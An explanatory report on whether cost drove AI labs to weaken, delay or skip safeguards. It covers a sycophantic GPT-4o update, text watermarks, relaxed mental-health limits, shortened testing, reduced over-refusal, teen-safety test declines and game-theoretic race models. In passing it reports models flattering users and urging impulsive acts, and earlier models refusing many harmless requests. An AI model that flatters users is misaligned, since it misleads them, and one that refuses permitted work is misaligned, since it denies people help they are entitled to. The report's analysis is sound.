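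Nearly all the numbers in this case come from Anthropic, including the 5% of sessions, the 0.03% of traffic, and the reductions of 85% and 60%. Journalists and benchmarking companies confirmed that Fable 5 diverted harmless requests, which supports the general account but not the exact figures. The narrower classifiers may also disrupt users less partly because they miss more dangerous requests, and outsiders can't check how many they miss.

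Anthropic kept the same arrangement when it launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer the model to everyone. Anthropic also cut the price by a fifth and expanded the programmes for organisations applying to use Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the new model had not reached the next level of biological risk, which might have required stricter measures. Five months after the first launch, people with hay fever could mostly get an answer from Fable, but drug developers still had to apply for access to Mythos.

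## When have labs weakened, hurried or skipped safeguards, and was cost the reason?

Anthropic explained many of its choices about Fable 5 as it made them. For most releases, outsiders can see what a lab shipped but have to work out why. Labs sometimes weaken or skip a safeguard for money or speed, as critics tend to assume, but they may also drop one because it doesn't work or because a better one has replaced it.

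### How to tell whether cost drove a decision

The perceived cost of a safeguard explains a lab's decision to drop it only if the lab would have kept it had managers thought the cost was low. Suppose a lab scraps a filter that delays every answer by a second and catches almost nothing. Staff may have complained about the delay for months, but if the lab would have scrapped the filter even without the delay, because it catches so little, the complaints don't explain the decision.

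Outsiders can't test whether a lab would have decided differently if a safeguard had cost less. Cost is a more likely reason if the lab had a working safeguard or could have waited for one, if the people deciding believed beforehand that it would lose them users, money or time, and if they had no other good reason to do without it. A survey or memo from before the decision is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, and a company's statement is more believable if it makes the company look bad.

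A decision can pass this test even if the managers were right about the cost.

### A popular update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

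The update seems to have weakened a safeguard by accident. The rewards OpenAI uses in reinforcement learning combine several scores for things like whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

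An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main score counts, training favours honesty. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, it favours flattery:

Honest: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

Flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

OpenAI still had a chance to stop the update before launch. Its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, so it had to decide whether to hold the update back on the testers' impressions alone. It launched because of the positive signals from users,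 and later called this "the wrong call".

Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over its testers' judgment. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery, because people often enjoy it. A trial with ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked the update.

OpenAI's account is unusually good evidence because the company had little to gain from admitting that user approval outweighed its own experts' doubts. But the account omits the names of the people who made the decision, and cost may not have been their reason. The testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style, so managers may have launched because they saw little danger rather than because they thought waiting would be expensive.

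Waiting would have done very little harm. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and users already had a working version of GPT-4o. They would have missed only an improvement that OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle. Instead, the company released the update, noticed the problem within two days, changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the old version.

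It would help to know how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. Overruling the testers was a reasonable mistake if they had doubted every update and the others turned out fine, but a much worse one if they rarely objected. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on the basis of testers' doubts even when user trials look good, which will presumably delay some harmless updates.

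### The watermark OpenAI held back

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company estimate whether its model wrote a passage. It could help teachers detect cheating or readers recognise mass-produced propaganda. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had developed one but not released it.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the technique, which goes back to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI. When a model writes, several next words are often equally good, and a random number settles which one it uses. A watermarked model gets that number from a secret key and the previous few words. The choices still look random to readers, but anyone with the key can check whether they match it.

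In a simplified watermark, a key determines which of two equally good words the model chooses each time, and text by anyone else matches the key half the time by chance. About one in 1,000 human texts with ten such choices would match on all of them (0.5¹⁰), and about one in a million with 20 choices. Real watermarks are noisier, but they also work poorly on short passages because chance matches are more likely.

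The Journal reported that the watermarking tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. OpenAI had found that it didn't make ChatGPT's answers worse. But in an April 2023 survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. According to the Journal's sources, the survey still worried senior staff when they discussed the watermark in June 2024. The staff agreed that the technology worked, but wanted to look for alternatives less controversial with users.

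This is close to the evidence the test requires, with a working safeguard, an estimate of its cost made before the decision, and people who took that estimate seriously. But the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI publicly gave other reasons, saying that people could defeat the watermark by rewording text with another model and that it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. These objections are reasonable, and Anthropic also concedes that a complete rewrite removes the watermark and that factual passages and code leave little room for one.

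The survey may have overstated how many users would cut back. People often say they will use a product less and then don't. If only one in ten of those who said so followed through, about 3% of users would cut back instead of 30%, and a manager could choose either figure without contradicting the survey. OpenAI could have learned more by turning the watermark on for some users and telling them about it.

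Anthropic's experience suggests that the watermark itself has almost no drawbacks. The company reported no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's writing in internal tests, a negligible effect on speed and no increase in price. It also cited a test by Google DeepMind, whose method it uses, in which users' ratings of watermarked Gemini answers didn't differ significantly from their ratings of unwatermarked ones.

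Those results measure whether people notice a drop in quality, whereas OpenAI had asked people in its survey whether they would object to being detectable. The results therefore don't show that OpenAI was wrong to worry. A student who wants to pass off an essay as their own may think the watermarked essay is excellent and still switch to another chatbot.

Anthropic adopted its watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, not because it had found the cost acceptable. Several other large AI companies agreed to do the same. Once the law required a watermark, losing some users who disliked it was no longer a reason to go without one. Anthropic applied the watermark worldwide because it didn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg pointed out that Anthropic disclosed the change through a help-page update and gave users no way to turn it off.

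### Relaxing the rules on mental health

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental-health problems. He said OpenAI would now relax the restrictions in most cases because it had new tools and had been able to reduce the serious problems.

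The safeguard and its cost are both clear here, and Altman, who described them, had the authority to decide. He also gave a second reason, that the company no longer needed such broad restrictions. Some evidence supports this. On 3 October, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better and guide people towards help, after working with more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update made responses that fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less common.

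That reduction would still leave between a fifth and a third of the poor responses. It also came before the restrictions were due to loosen, so it isn't evidence of how the model would behave without them. The strongest evidence for relaxing the restrictions would have come from testing the new model under both sets of rules, with people in distress and people who were not.

Broad restrictions can seem to have very large drawbacks when few people need them. Later that month, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which means more than 600 users showed no such signs for each one who did. If the restrictions made ChatGPT slightly less useful to each of the others, the total loss could be large, but one death is not comparable with hundreds of slightly stilted conversations. Altman gave no figure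 for how many people found ChatGPT less useful, or how much less.

Cost was probably decisive here, because a company has no reason to relax a restriction that bothers nobody. But the decision wasn't necessarily careless. If the new tools worked as well as Altman suggested, OpenAI replaced the old safeguard with a more precise one.

### Less time for testing

A lab that cuts its testing short may not notice that a model needs a safeguard. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that came out a few days later. The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the process, thought the tests had become less thorough and blamed competitive pressure.

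One person who tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months of testing. A one-week test would have missed them. METR also wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time before the model's release.

OpenAI responded that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both accounts could be true. Automation can cut the time needed to run a set of questions from weeks to an afternoon, but it may not help an expert look for unexpected dangers. The number of days spent on testing is therefore a poor measure of how much testing OpenAI gave up. More time might not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because OpenAI had no test for it.

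The report is decent evidence that OpenAI hurried and that people close to the work believed rivals were the reason. It is weaker evidence of what the executives believed, because testers know how much time they get but may not hear the discussions in which that was decided.

eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 in late December 2025 or early January 2026, but released it earlier in December. The company had recently declared a "code red" over the success of rival models. That is a good reason to suspect hurry, but OpenAI might have finished its safety work early or moved staff from other projects. Outsiders can't count this as a skipped safeguard without knowing which tests OpenAI planned and which it ran.

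### When models began to refuse less

The best-known cuts in over-refusal came in early 2024, after users had mocked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2 for declining harmless requests. XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, includes harmless questions that sound violent, such as how to "kill" a computer process. With Meta's original instructions, Llama 2 refused 38% of the test's harmless questions outright.

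When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily. It reported that wrongful refusals on XSTest had fallen from about 35% with Claude 2.1 to 9% with Claude 3 Opus, its largest model. A month later, Meta wrote in Llama 3's model card that over-refusal could harm the user's experience and might even be dangerous in some contexts. Meta had changed its training in response to complaints from developers.

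Both companies therefore gave the burden on users as a reason, which is direct evidence that this burden mattered. They weakened a safeguard if their models also began refusing fewer harmful requests. Suppose a hypothetical model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 35% of harmless ones, and its developer reduces refusals of harmless requests to 9%.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference (Youden's J) |
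|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 35% | 0.55 |
| After better training | 88% | 9% | 0.79 |
| After simply refusing less | 65% | 9% | 0.56 |

A user with harmless questions would notice the same improvement in both new versions, but only the better-trained one distinguishes harmful from harmless requests more accurately. With the other, the developer has accepted more harm in exchange for fewer complaints.

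For Llama 3, the evidence points partly to the second kind of change. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which tested many models on harmless and toxic prompts, found that Llama 3 refused far fewer harmless prompts than Llama 2 but also refused fewer toxic ones. The researchers still considered this a better balance. Across all the models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, so most developers at the time seem to have reduced one kind of mistake, answering toxic prompts or refusing harmless ones, by making more of the other.

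Anthropic said that Claude 3 still recognised real harm and so presented the change as a gain in precision, which is plausible for a new and more capable model. But Claude 3 differed from Claude 2.1 in much more than its safety training, so some of the improvement may have come from a better understanding of language. If so, the companies hadn't found a way to make the old models safe with fewer wrongful refusals, and a manager in 2023 who thought that safety meant many such refusals may have been right at the time.

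### GPT-6 Luna and the tests for under-18s

OpenAI began giving GPT-6 Luna to free ChatGPT users on 8 October 2026, the day after it published the model's system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). According to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026), an AI-written article that summarises and quotes the card, Luna did significantly worse than the model it replaced on three tests for users under 18. These covered age-restricted content, sexual content and emotional reliance (depending on the chatbot for emotional support). Luna also did worse on self-harm, gore and sexual content in the general tests.

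The declines could still be small. On a test of 2,000 prompts, a drop from 95% to 93% in acceptable answers would be statistically significant. OpenAI also warned that it makes these tests deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

OpenAI gave several reasons for not being alarmed. Staff had read the failed answers and found them "generally low severity". The new models more often answered factual questions about self-harm while pointing people to professional help. OpenAI also runs answers to younger users through an extra filter, which it left out of the tests. And it considered the emotional-reliance test too sensitive, because the model lost marks for calling users "bro" or "bestie".

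Each explanation could be correct, but OpenAI offered them after seeing the results. People who want to launch will look harder for faults in a test the model failed than in one it passed. OpenAI could have checked the last explanation by rescoring both models while ignoring nicknames. The extra filter matters most, and a test of the complete product with that filter would show whether teenagers were any less safe.

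At the time of the GPT-4o case in 2025, OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of its launch process. By October 2026 it had a test, published a poor result and launched anyway. A test gives a lab more information, but someone still has to decide whether a bad score should delay a launch.

Independent testing gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's other protections for teenagers. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) described tests by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on technology. A tester posing as a 13-year-old talked to ChatGPT about self-harm for 15 minutes without setting off the alert that is supposed to warn a parent in such cases, and even an hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder didn't set it off. Some other protections worked. The tests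 came before Luna reached free users and did not isolate the extra filter, so they don't show that the filter fails.

The card's reported explanations for OpenAI's decision to go ahead all concern risk, and none mentions lost users or the cost of a delay. A commercial motive is plausible, since Luna replaced the model that everyone on the free plan used. But holding it back would also have kept those users on an older model, and OpenAI reported that the new models were more honest and better at resisting jailbreaks. The decision-makers may have weighed all the results and judged the new model safer overall. The available evidence shows that OpenAI tolerated a decline on some safety tests, but not what it thought it would lose by waiting.

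### Tightening the rules three weeks later

On 30 October, OpenAI announced stricter limits on what ChatGPT would tell teenagers about weapons and security systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reported that the limits would apply even in chats that seemed harmless. For example, a 16-year-old writing an essay on the First World War might get a vaguer answer about how a machine gun works. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also planned to limit reconstructions of past mass attacks for users of all ages and to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

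OpenAI accepted more false positives here, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so it doesn't always give way when a safeguard will annoy users. It may have expected this one to cost little, because teenagers are a minority of users and rarely pay for large subscriptions. Or it may have thought that leaving the rules alone would cost more, given the lawsuits and public anger that could follow an attack by a teenager who had used ChatGPT. Either explanation could be true even if the company's concern for safety hasn't changed in the three weeks since it released Luna.

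### Decisions that leave no record

These cases are not a fair sample of what labs do. Outsiders know about them because something went wrong in public, a company chose to explain itself, or staff talked to a reporter. OpenAI hadn't announced the GPT-4o update beforehand, and if the model had become only slightly more flattering, the company would probably never have published the testers' doubts.

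Most decisions to weaken a safeguard are probably much less visible. An engineer might raise a classifier's threshold to cut complaints, or a manager might leave a proposed test off the schedule. Someone may never suggest a safeguard because they expect colleagues to find it too expensive. Nobody outside the company can observe these choices, and a decision not to suggest a safeguard may leave no record inside it either.

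This missing evidence could mislead in either direction. Suppose a lab weakens 100 safeguards, 40 because of cost and 60 because they didn't work, so the true share driven by cost is 40%. If the lab hides most of the decisions it made for cost, outsiders might learn about 5% of those and 20% of the others. They would see two cases driven by cost and 12 that were not, and conclude that cost was the reason in one case out of seven. But staff may be more likely to leak a decision when they think the lab put profit first. If outsiders learned about 20% of the decisions made for cost and 5% of the others, they would see eight cases driven by cost and three that were not, and conclude that cost was the reason in nearly three cases out of four.

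The record also makes the more open companies look worse. OpenAI appears in most of these cases, partly because more people use ChatGPT than any other chatbot and reporters follow it closely. But the best evidence about GPT-4o and GPT-6 Luna comes from what OpenAI published, and a lab that made the same decisions without explaining them would not be on the list.

The record largely leaves out cases in which a lab considered dropping a safeguard but kept it. The accident studies behind Rasmussen's model have a similar gap.

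### How well the evidence supports cost as the reason

The table ranks the cases by how strong the evidence is that perceived cost drove the decision, strongest first. In the last two rows, a lab added or tightened a safeguard.

| Case | Cost at stake | Who decided | Main alternative explanation | Evidence that cost drove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health restrictions, 2025 | ChatGPT less useful to many users | Announced by Altman | New tools made broad limits unnecessary | Strong: the chief executive named the cost |
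| Fewer refusals in Llama 3 and Claude 3, 2024 | Harmless requests refused | Meta and Anthropic; individuals unknown | Better models could tell requests apart | Strong for the motive; less clear that safety fell |
| OpenAI's text watermark, held back by 2024 | Users might switch to a rival | Senior OpenAI staff | Easy to evade; unfair to some writers | Fairly strong: a survey from before the decision, but anonymous sources |
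| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Losing an update that users liked | OpenAI; individuals unknown | Testers hadn't identified a danger | Moderate: OpenAI admitted that user approval decided it |
| Shorter testing, 2025 | Time lost to rivals | OpenAI; individuals unknown | Faster, automated tests | Moderate: several insiders, but OpenAI disputed their account |
| Early launch of GPT-5.2, 2025 | Time lost to rivals | OpenAI; individuals unknown | Safety work may have been complete | Weak: no known safeguard skipped |
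| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | None stated | OpenAI; individuals unknown | Declines judged minor; other safety gains | Weak: a motive is plausible but undocumented |
| Anthropic's text watermark, 2026 | Almost none measured; users' reaction unknown | Anthropic, under EU law | Not applicable | Safeguard added because the law required it |
| Weapons answers for teenagers, October 2026 | Harmless questions restricted | OpenAI; individuals unknown | Not applicable | Safeguard tightened despite the cost to users |

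## How do rivals change the cost a lab will accept?

When OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users about its text watermark, it asked what they would do if a rival's chatbot didn't have one. In that case, users who disliked the watermark could have switched to the rival. If every chatbot had a watermark, most of those users would have had no better alternative. A lab can therefore lose many more users by adopting a safeguard alone than by adopting it along with its rivals.

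Even a lab with no rivals would probably adopt too few safeguards, because much of the harm that safeguards prevent would fall on outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack. A lab that doesn't have to pay for that harm has less reason to prevent it.

### Two labs and one safeguard

The basic decision rule compares the loss a safeguard avoids with what managers think it costs. For a lab with competitors, the cost has two parts:

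(p₀ − p₁) × L > c + m

Here c is the yearly cost of running the safeguard, and m is the profit the lab loses each year because customers move to rivals.

Two hypothetical, identical labs are considering the same safeguard. As in the earlier example, it cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion loss from 3% to 1%, which is worth $100 million a year to each lab. Running it costs each lab $60 million a year. If only one lab adopts it, customers worth $90 million a year in profit switch to the other. If both adopt it, nobody switches. The table shows each lab's yearly gain or loss compared with neither adopting it.

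| | Rival ships it | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab ships it | +$40 million | −$50 million |
| Lab skips it | +$90 million | $0 |

Each lab earns more by skipping the safeguard, whatever its rival does, so both skip it. Each would gain $40 million a year if both shipped it, so a law requiring both to ship it would leave them better off.

This depends on the $90 million, the hardest number for a lab to estimate. If customers worth only $30 million would switch, a lab would gain $10 million by shipping the safeguard even if no rival did, so no law would be needed. A manager who wrongly believes the figure is $90 million will skip the safeguard and may sincerely tell legislators that no lab can afford to ship it alone.

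Now suppose an incident would also do $20 billion of damage to outsiders that neither lab would have to pay for. Each lab's safeguard then saves outsiders $400 million a year on average. If the safeguard cost $120 million a year to run instead of $60 million, a lab would lose $20 million a year even if its rival had to adopt one too. Both labs would have a financial reason to oppose the law, although each safeguard would prevent $500 million of harm a year. Binding every lab to the same rule stops customers from switching, but it doesn't make the labs pay for harm to outsiders.

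*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the incentive to race, in a mathematical model of AI development, into impatience for future rewards, harm that falls on others, and the advantage of beating a rival. A rule that slowed every lab equally would directly remove only the last.

### How a race reduces safety

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

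A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is "enmity", which measures how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

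s = Δ / e

Here Δ is the leader's capability advantage over the runner-up. The formula comes from comparing the runner-up's two options. To win, it would have to choose a safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's level, s, which gives it an expected result of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better for the runner-up only if s is greater than Δ / e, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ / e without provoking a challenge.

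With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60%. More teams increase the danger because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

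Armstrong and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows even its own capability and 67% if both know their own and each other's. A team that knows its rival is close can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

These percentages depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and that each team chooses its safety level only once. But AI labs sell competing products at the same time and release new models several times a year, so a lab that falls behind in March may lead in June. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every firm equally. A company that could cause a disaster and escape most of the damage would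 have even less reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

Changing the assumptions can reverse the result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can be sure that the other is doing so. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams can never cooperate, so knowing more about one another only helps them compete. Whether labs should reveal more about their capabilities therefore depends partly on whether they have an agreement that they need to verify.

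Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms can keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when high. If that holds for real labs, a lab's beliefs about the danger matter as much as its beliefs about the cost of slowing down.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. It examined whether their choices depended mainly on the level of risk, their attitude to risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed people towards unsafe choices. The participants were not running AI companies, where colleagues, boards and lawyers can restrain a worried executive. But the result suggests that a lab's willingness to adopt a safeguard may change from month to month with its position in the race, even if the safeguard and its cost stay the same.

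*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them compete. In the model, subsidizing the more safety-conscious developers did not reliably improve safety unless they cared much more about it than their competitors did. The researchers calculated equilibria for particular parameter values, so other values could give a different result.

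### Why cheaper safety can mean more risk

In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three co-authors questioned the assumption that labs would become safer if safeguards reduced performance less. They also built an interactive version of their model. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces it with a scenario in which researchers discover how to make many AI systems safe with fairly little loss of performance, and tell every company and government how to do it. It asks whether AI systems would always become safer as a result.

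Better safeguards might not reduce the danger, because a lab can use them to take on more risk. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster in a car with better brakes. Suppose each step up in capability adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, and a lab stops after ten steps, at 2%. A new safeguard then halves the added risk to 0.1 points per step.

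| Lab's response to the safeguard | Steps taken | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same capability | 10 | 1% |
| Goes somewhat further | 15 | 1.5% |
| Doubles its steps | 20 | 2% |
| Goes further still | 25 | 2.5% |

If a safeguard halves the danger of each step, total risk rises only if the lab then takes more than twice as many steps. Competition makes such a strong response more likely. If the safeguard is available to every lab, each can expect its rivals to go further too, and a lab that stopped at ten steps would fall behind. Risk compensation can also occur without competition, when a developer values the extra capability more than the extra safety.

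*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research may not be enough alone, and that its supporters also need to think about how companies will use it. The model doesn't show that lowering the cost of safeguards usually increases risk. The effect on risk depends on how strongly labs respond, which nobody seems to have measured at AI companies.

Anthropic's move from the restricted Claude Mythos Preview to the publicly sold Fable 5 shows what such a response could look like. Fable 5's stricter safeguards lowered the risk from each user but also let Anthropic serve many more users. Outsiders can't tell whether total risk rose or fell without an estimate of both effects.

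### How the burden changes as models improve

How much a lab will pay for safety also depends on whether safety gets more expensive as models improve. A safety tax function describes how much a developer must spend to keep a technology safe at each level of capability. "Tax" here means all spending on safety as a share of spending on capability, which is broader than its meaning in research on safety training.

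Some problems need solving only once. For example, engineers with a good error-correcting code can keep using it at little extra cost. Computer security needs repeated work because every new system gives attackers new openings. The table shows the safety spending that three imaginary technologies would need.

| Total spent on capability | Problem solved once | Problem that keeps pace | Problem that gets harder |
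|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $200 million (20%) | $100 million (10%) | $50 million (5%) |
| $10 billion | $300 million (3%) | $1 billion (10%) | $2 billion (20%) |
| $100 billion | $300 million (0.3%) | $10 billion (10%) | $60 billion (60%) |

Suppose competition limits a lab to spending 15% of its budget on safety. If safety takes a constant share below that limit, the lab can always afford it. If the share rises as budgets grow, the lab can afford it at $1 billion but not at $10 billion, so we can't infer much about its later behavior from its good early record. If the problem only has to be solved once, the cost is hardest to meet at the beginning, and a temporary agreement between labs might be enough to get them past it. The highest share that safety requires matters more than the average, because a single period when no lab can afford it alone could be enough for a disaster.

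The idea assumes that a definite amount of safety counts as enough. In practice, extra spending usually lowers the risk gradually, and people disagree about how much risk to accept. Nobody knows the shape of the curve for AI either, so the idea can help organise the argument about future costs but can't forecast them.

### Rivals in the labs' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both account for competitors in their safety policies. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still kept its safeguards "at a level more protective".

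Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, but one argument for it doesn't depend on lost customers. Suppose ten people want help with a weapon, and a rival's unprotected model would give it to nine of them. A strict OpenAI safeguard would then stop only the tenth, but it would block just as many harmless requests as it would if the rival's model didn't exist.

The danger is that several labs could reason this way at once. If each needs only to be somewhat more protective than the least careful developer, that developer sets the standard for all of them. The public announcement is probably the most useful of the four conditions because it would let outsiders object. OpenAI's explanation of the framework still included the clause in June 2026. The company has since begun rewriting its safety rules because of the Hugging Face incident, so the clause could change.

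Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as including a commitment to pause development. But a footnote in the policy made an exception much like OpenAI's. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another leading developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and make the case to the US government for regulation.

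In February 2026, Anthropic divided its Responsible Scaling Policy into measures it plans to take whatever other companies do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, attributes this to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

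In its account of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had put its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons in place on its own and "at reasonable costs", but that this might not remain true for more capable models. It cited a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that defence against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. In the terms of the last table, Anthropic expects the problem to get harder.

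Anthropic gave two reasons besides the expected cost. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act, and the American government had become less interested in regulation. Mowshowitz criticized the company in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that it was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

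An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. "Highly capable" models here are those that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
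| All competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless competitor, the most dangerous situation in the racing models. Since April the policy has included a note that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too, but it does not commit the company to doing so.

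The last row is a rare written safety rule that depends on cost. Anthropic has to make the effort only if the safeguard would cost it no more than it cost the competitor. Anthropic must estimate its own cost, probably without knowing what the competitor spent. Too high an estimate would release the company from the commitment without anyone deciding to be less safe.

### Asking for rules that bind everyone

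On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later it had more than 1,200. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the letter's signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, such as ways to verify that every company was complying. They did not ask any company to slow down, so signing the letter required little of the companies. OpenAI's chief executive said the company helped shape the wording, and OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

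The signatories said the labs could not slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, which the two imaginary labs also face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does.

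Real labs may be in a slightly different position. Suppose the lab that ships the safeguard alone still loses $90 million, but its rival gains only $30 million because many of the departing customers stop using AI altogether. If the rival ships the safeguard, the lab now gains $40 million by shipping it too and only $30 million by not shipping it. Each lab would ship the safeguard if it could be sure the other was doing the same. Reliable verification would then be enough, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the labs would also need penalties for cheating.

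By November, Amodei was calling for legislation. The second part of his essay on pacing proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside the labs. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases, and wanted labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. The same day, OpenAI's leaders published a proposal for shared limits that labs could pass only after proving their safeguards.

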